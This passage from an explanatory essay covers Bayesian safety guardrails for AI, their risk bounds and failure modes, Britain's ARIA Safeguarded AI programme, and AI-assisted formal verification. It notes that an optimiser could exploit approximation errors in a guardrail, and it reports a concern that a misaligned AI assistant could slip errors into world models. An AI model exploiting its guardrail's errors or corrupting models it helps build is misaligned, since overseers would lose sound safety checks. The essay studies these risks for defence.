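| Wet | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Icy | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The cautious theory is "wet", so the guardrail estimates a 20% risk, although the weighted average of the three theories is only about 3%. If the data are independent samples from the same source and the true theory is among the candidates, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on, the guardrail's estimate cannot be below the true risk, because the cautious theory's w × h is at least as large as the true theory's and its w is no larger, so its h must be at least as large. Before then, the estimate can be too low. For example, if the road is in fact icy, the true risk is 100%, but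 the guardrail estimates 20%.

A second result covers data that depend on one another, as when the system's own actions affect what it observes. By an argument like Ville's inequality, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability (its plausibility before any data), except with probability at most δ. This gives

true probability of harm ≤ (largest w × h) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

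The bound holds for every possible action at once, so searching through many actions does not weaken it. The bound is also very cautious. With a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, the guardrail can certify a risk below 1% only if the largest product is below 0.000005. Even after it had identified the true theory almost with certainty, it would reject an action with a real risk of one in 100,000.

Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates. If the designers leave out ice, its prior is zero and the bound would divide by zero. After a dry summer, the guardrail would assign a probability of almost 1 to the road being dry and would approve the same speed in January.

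Designers could include every theory that a computer program can express, but they would have to spread the prior over all of them. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down might get a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, which would make the bound useless in practice. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for such a large class. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks, which improve with more training, but an optimiser could exploit the errors in the approximation.

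### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice among those with published budgets. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems to use them, and applications with quantitative safety guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains.

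In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition for the second part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, that general AI systems would probably soon be able to do the work for which the programme had planned to train specialised ones, and that it was more likely than not that no team would have won. ARIA later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, though existing projects could finish. ARIA had intended the applications to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service, on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this assumption wrong.

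Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools instead. Ammann adds that the plan also changed because early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan starts with cybersecurity and will extend to physical systems, such as medical devices and industrial plants, as the tools mature. The thesis cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

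None of these reasons is that researchers tried to model physical systems and failed, so the change is not evidence against guarantees for such systems, though it means the programme will produce less evidence for them. Software is also easier to start with, because results come faster and the models are more exact. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. Such a firewall could stop an attacker from sending false commands to a power station, but its proof would not show that the legitimate commands keep the grid stable.

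### Cheaper proofs and unchanged measurements

AI has since made software much easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

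The proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs hold only if the input is smaller than 64 MB and the program runs in a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and Linux. These proofs therefore also depend on a model of the programs' surroundings. But chip designers try to follow the published RISC-V standard, whereas roads and pedestrians are not designed to match a specification of how they behave.

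Pure mathematics has advanced in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own (*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested in 2023 that AI might be about to overtake people at proving theorems, and later progress supports that suggestion.

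Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving, but argued that modelling and specification, which come earlier, are harder. The new proofs don't refute this, because even a proof that took no effort would leave doubt about whether the model fits the machine. That doubt limited what the proof could show in the autopilot example.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help improve the model. Engineers can repeat a proof for many ranges of friction or delay to find out which assumptions matter most, and then measure those quantities more carefully. They can also redo a proof as soon as a measurement contradicts the model. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of world models and search for counterexamples, but advises against automating the work fully, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could introduce errors into the model. Modellers also have to gather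 much of the necessary knowledge outside the computer. To model pharmaceutical supply chains for the British programme, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.
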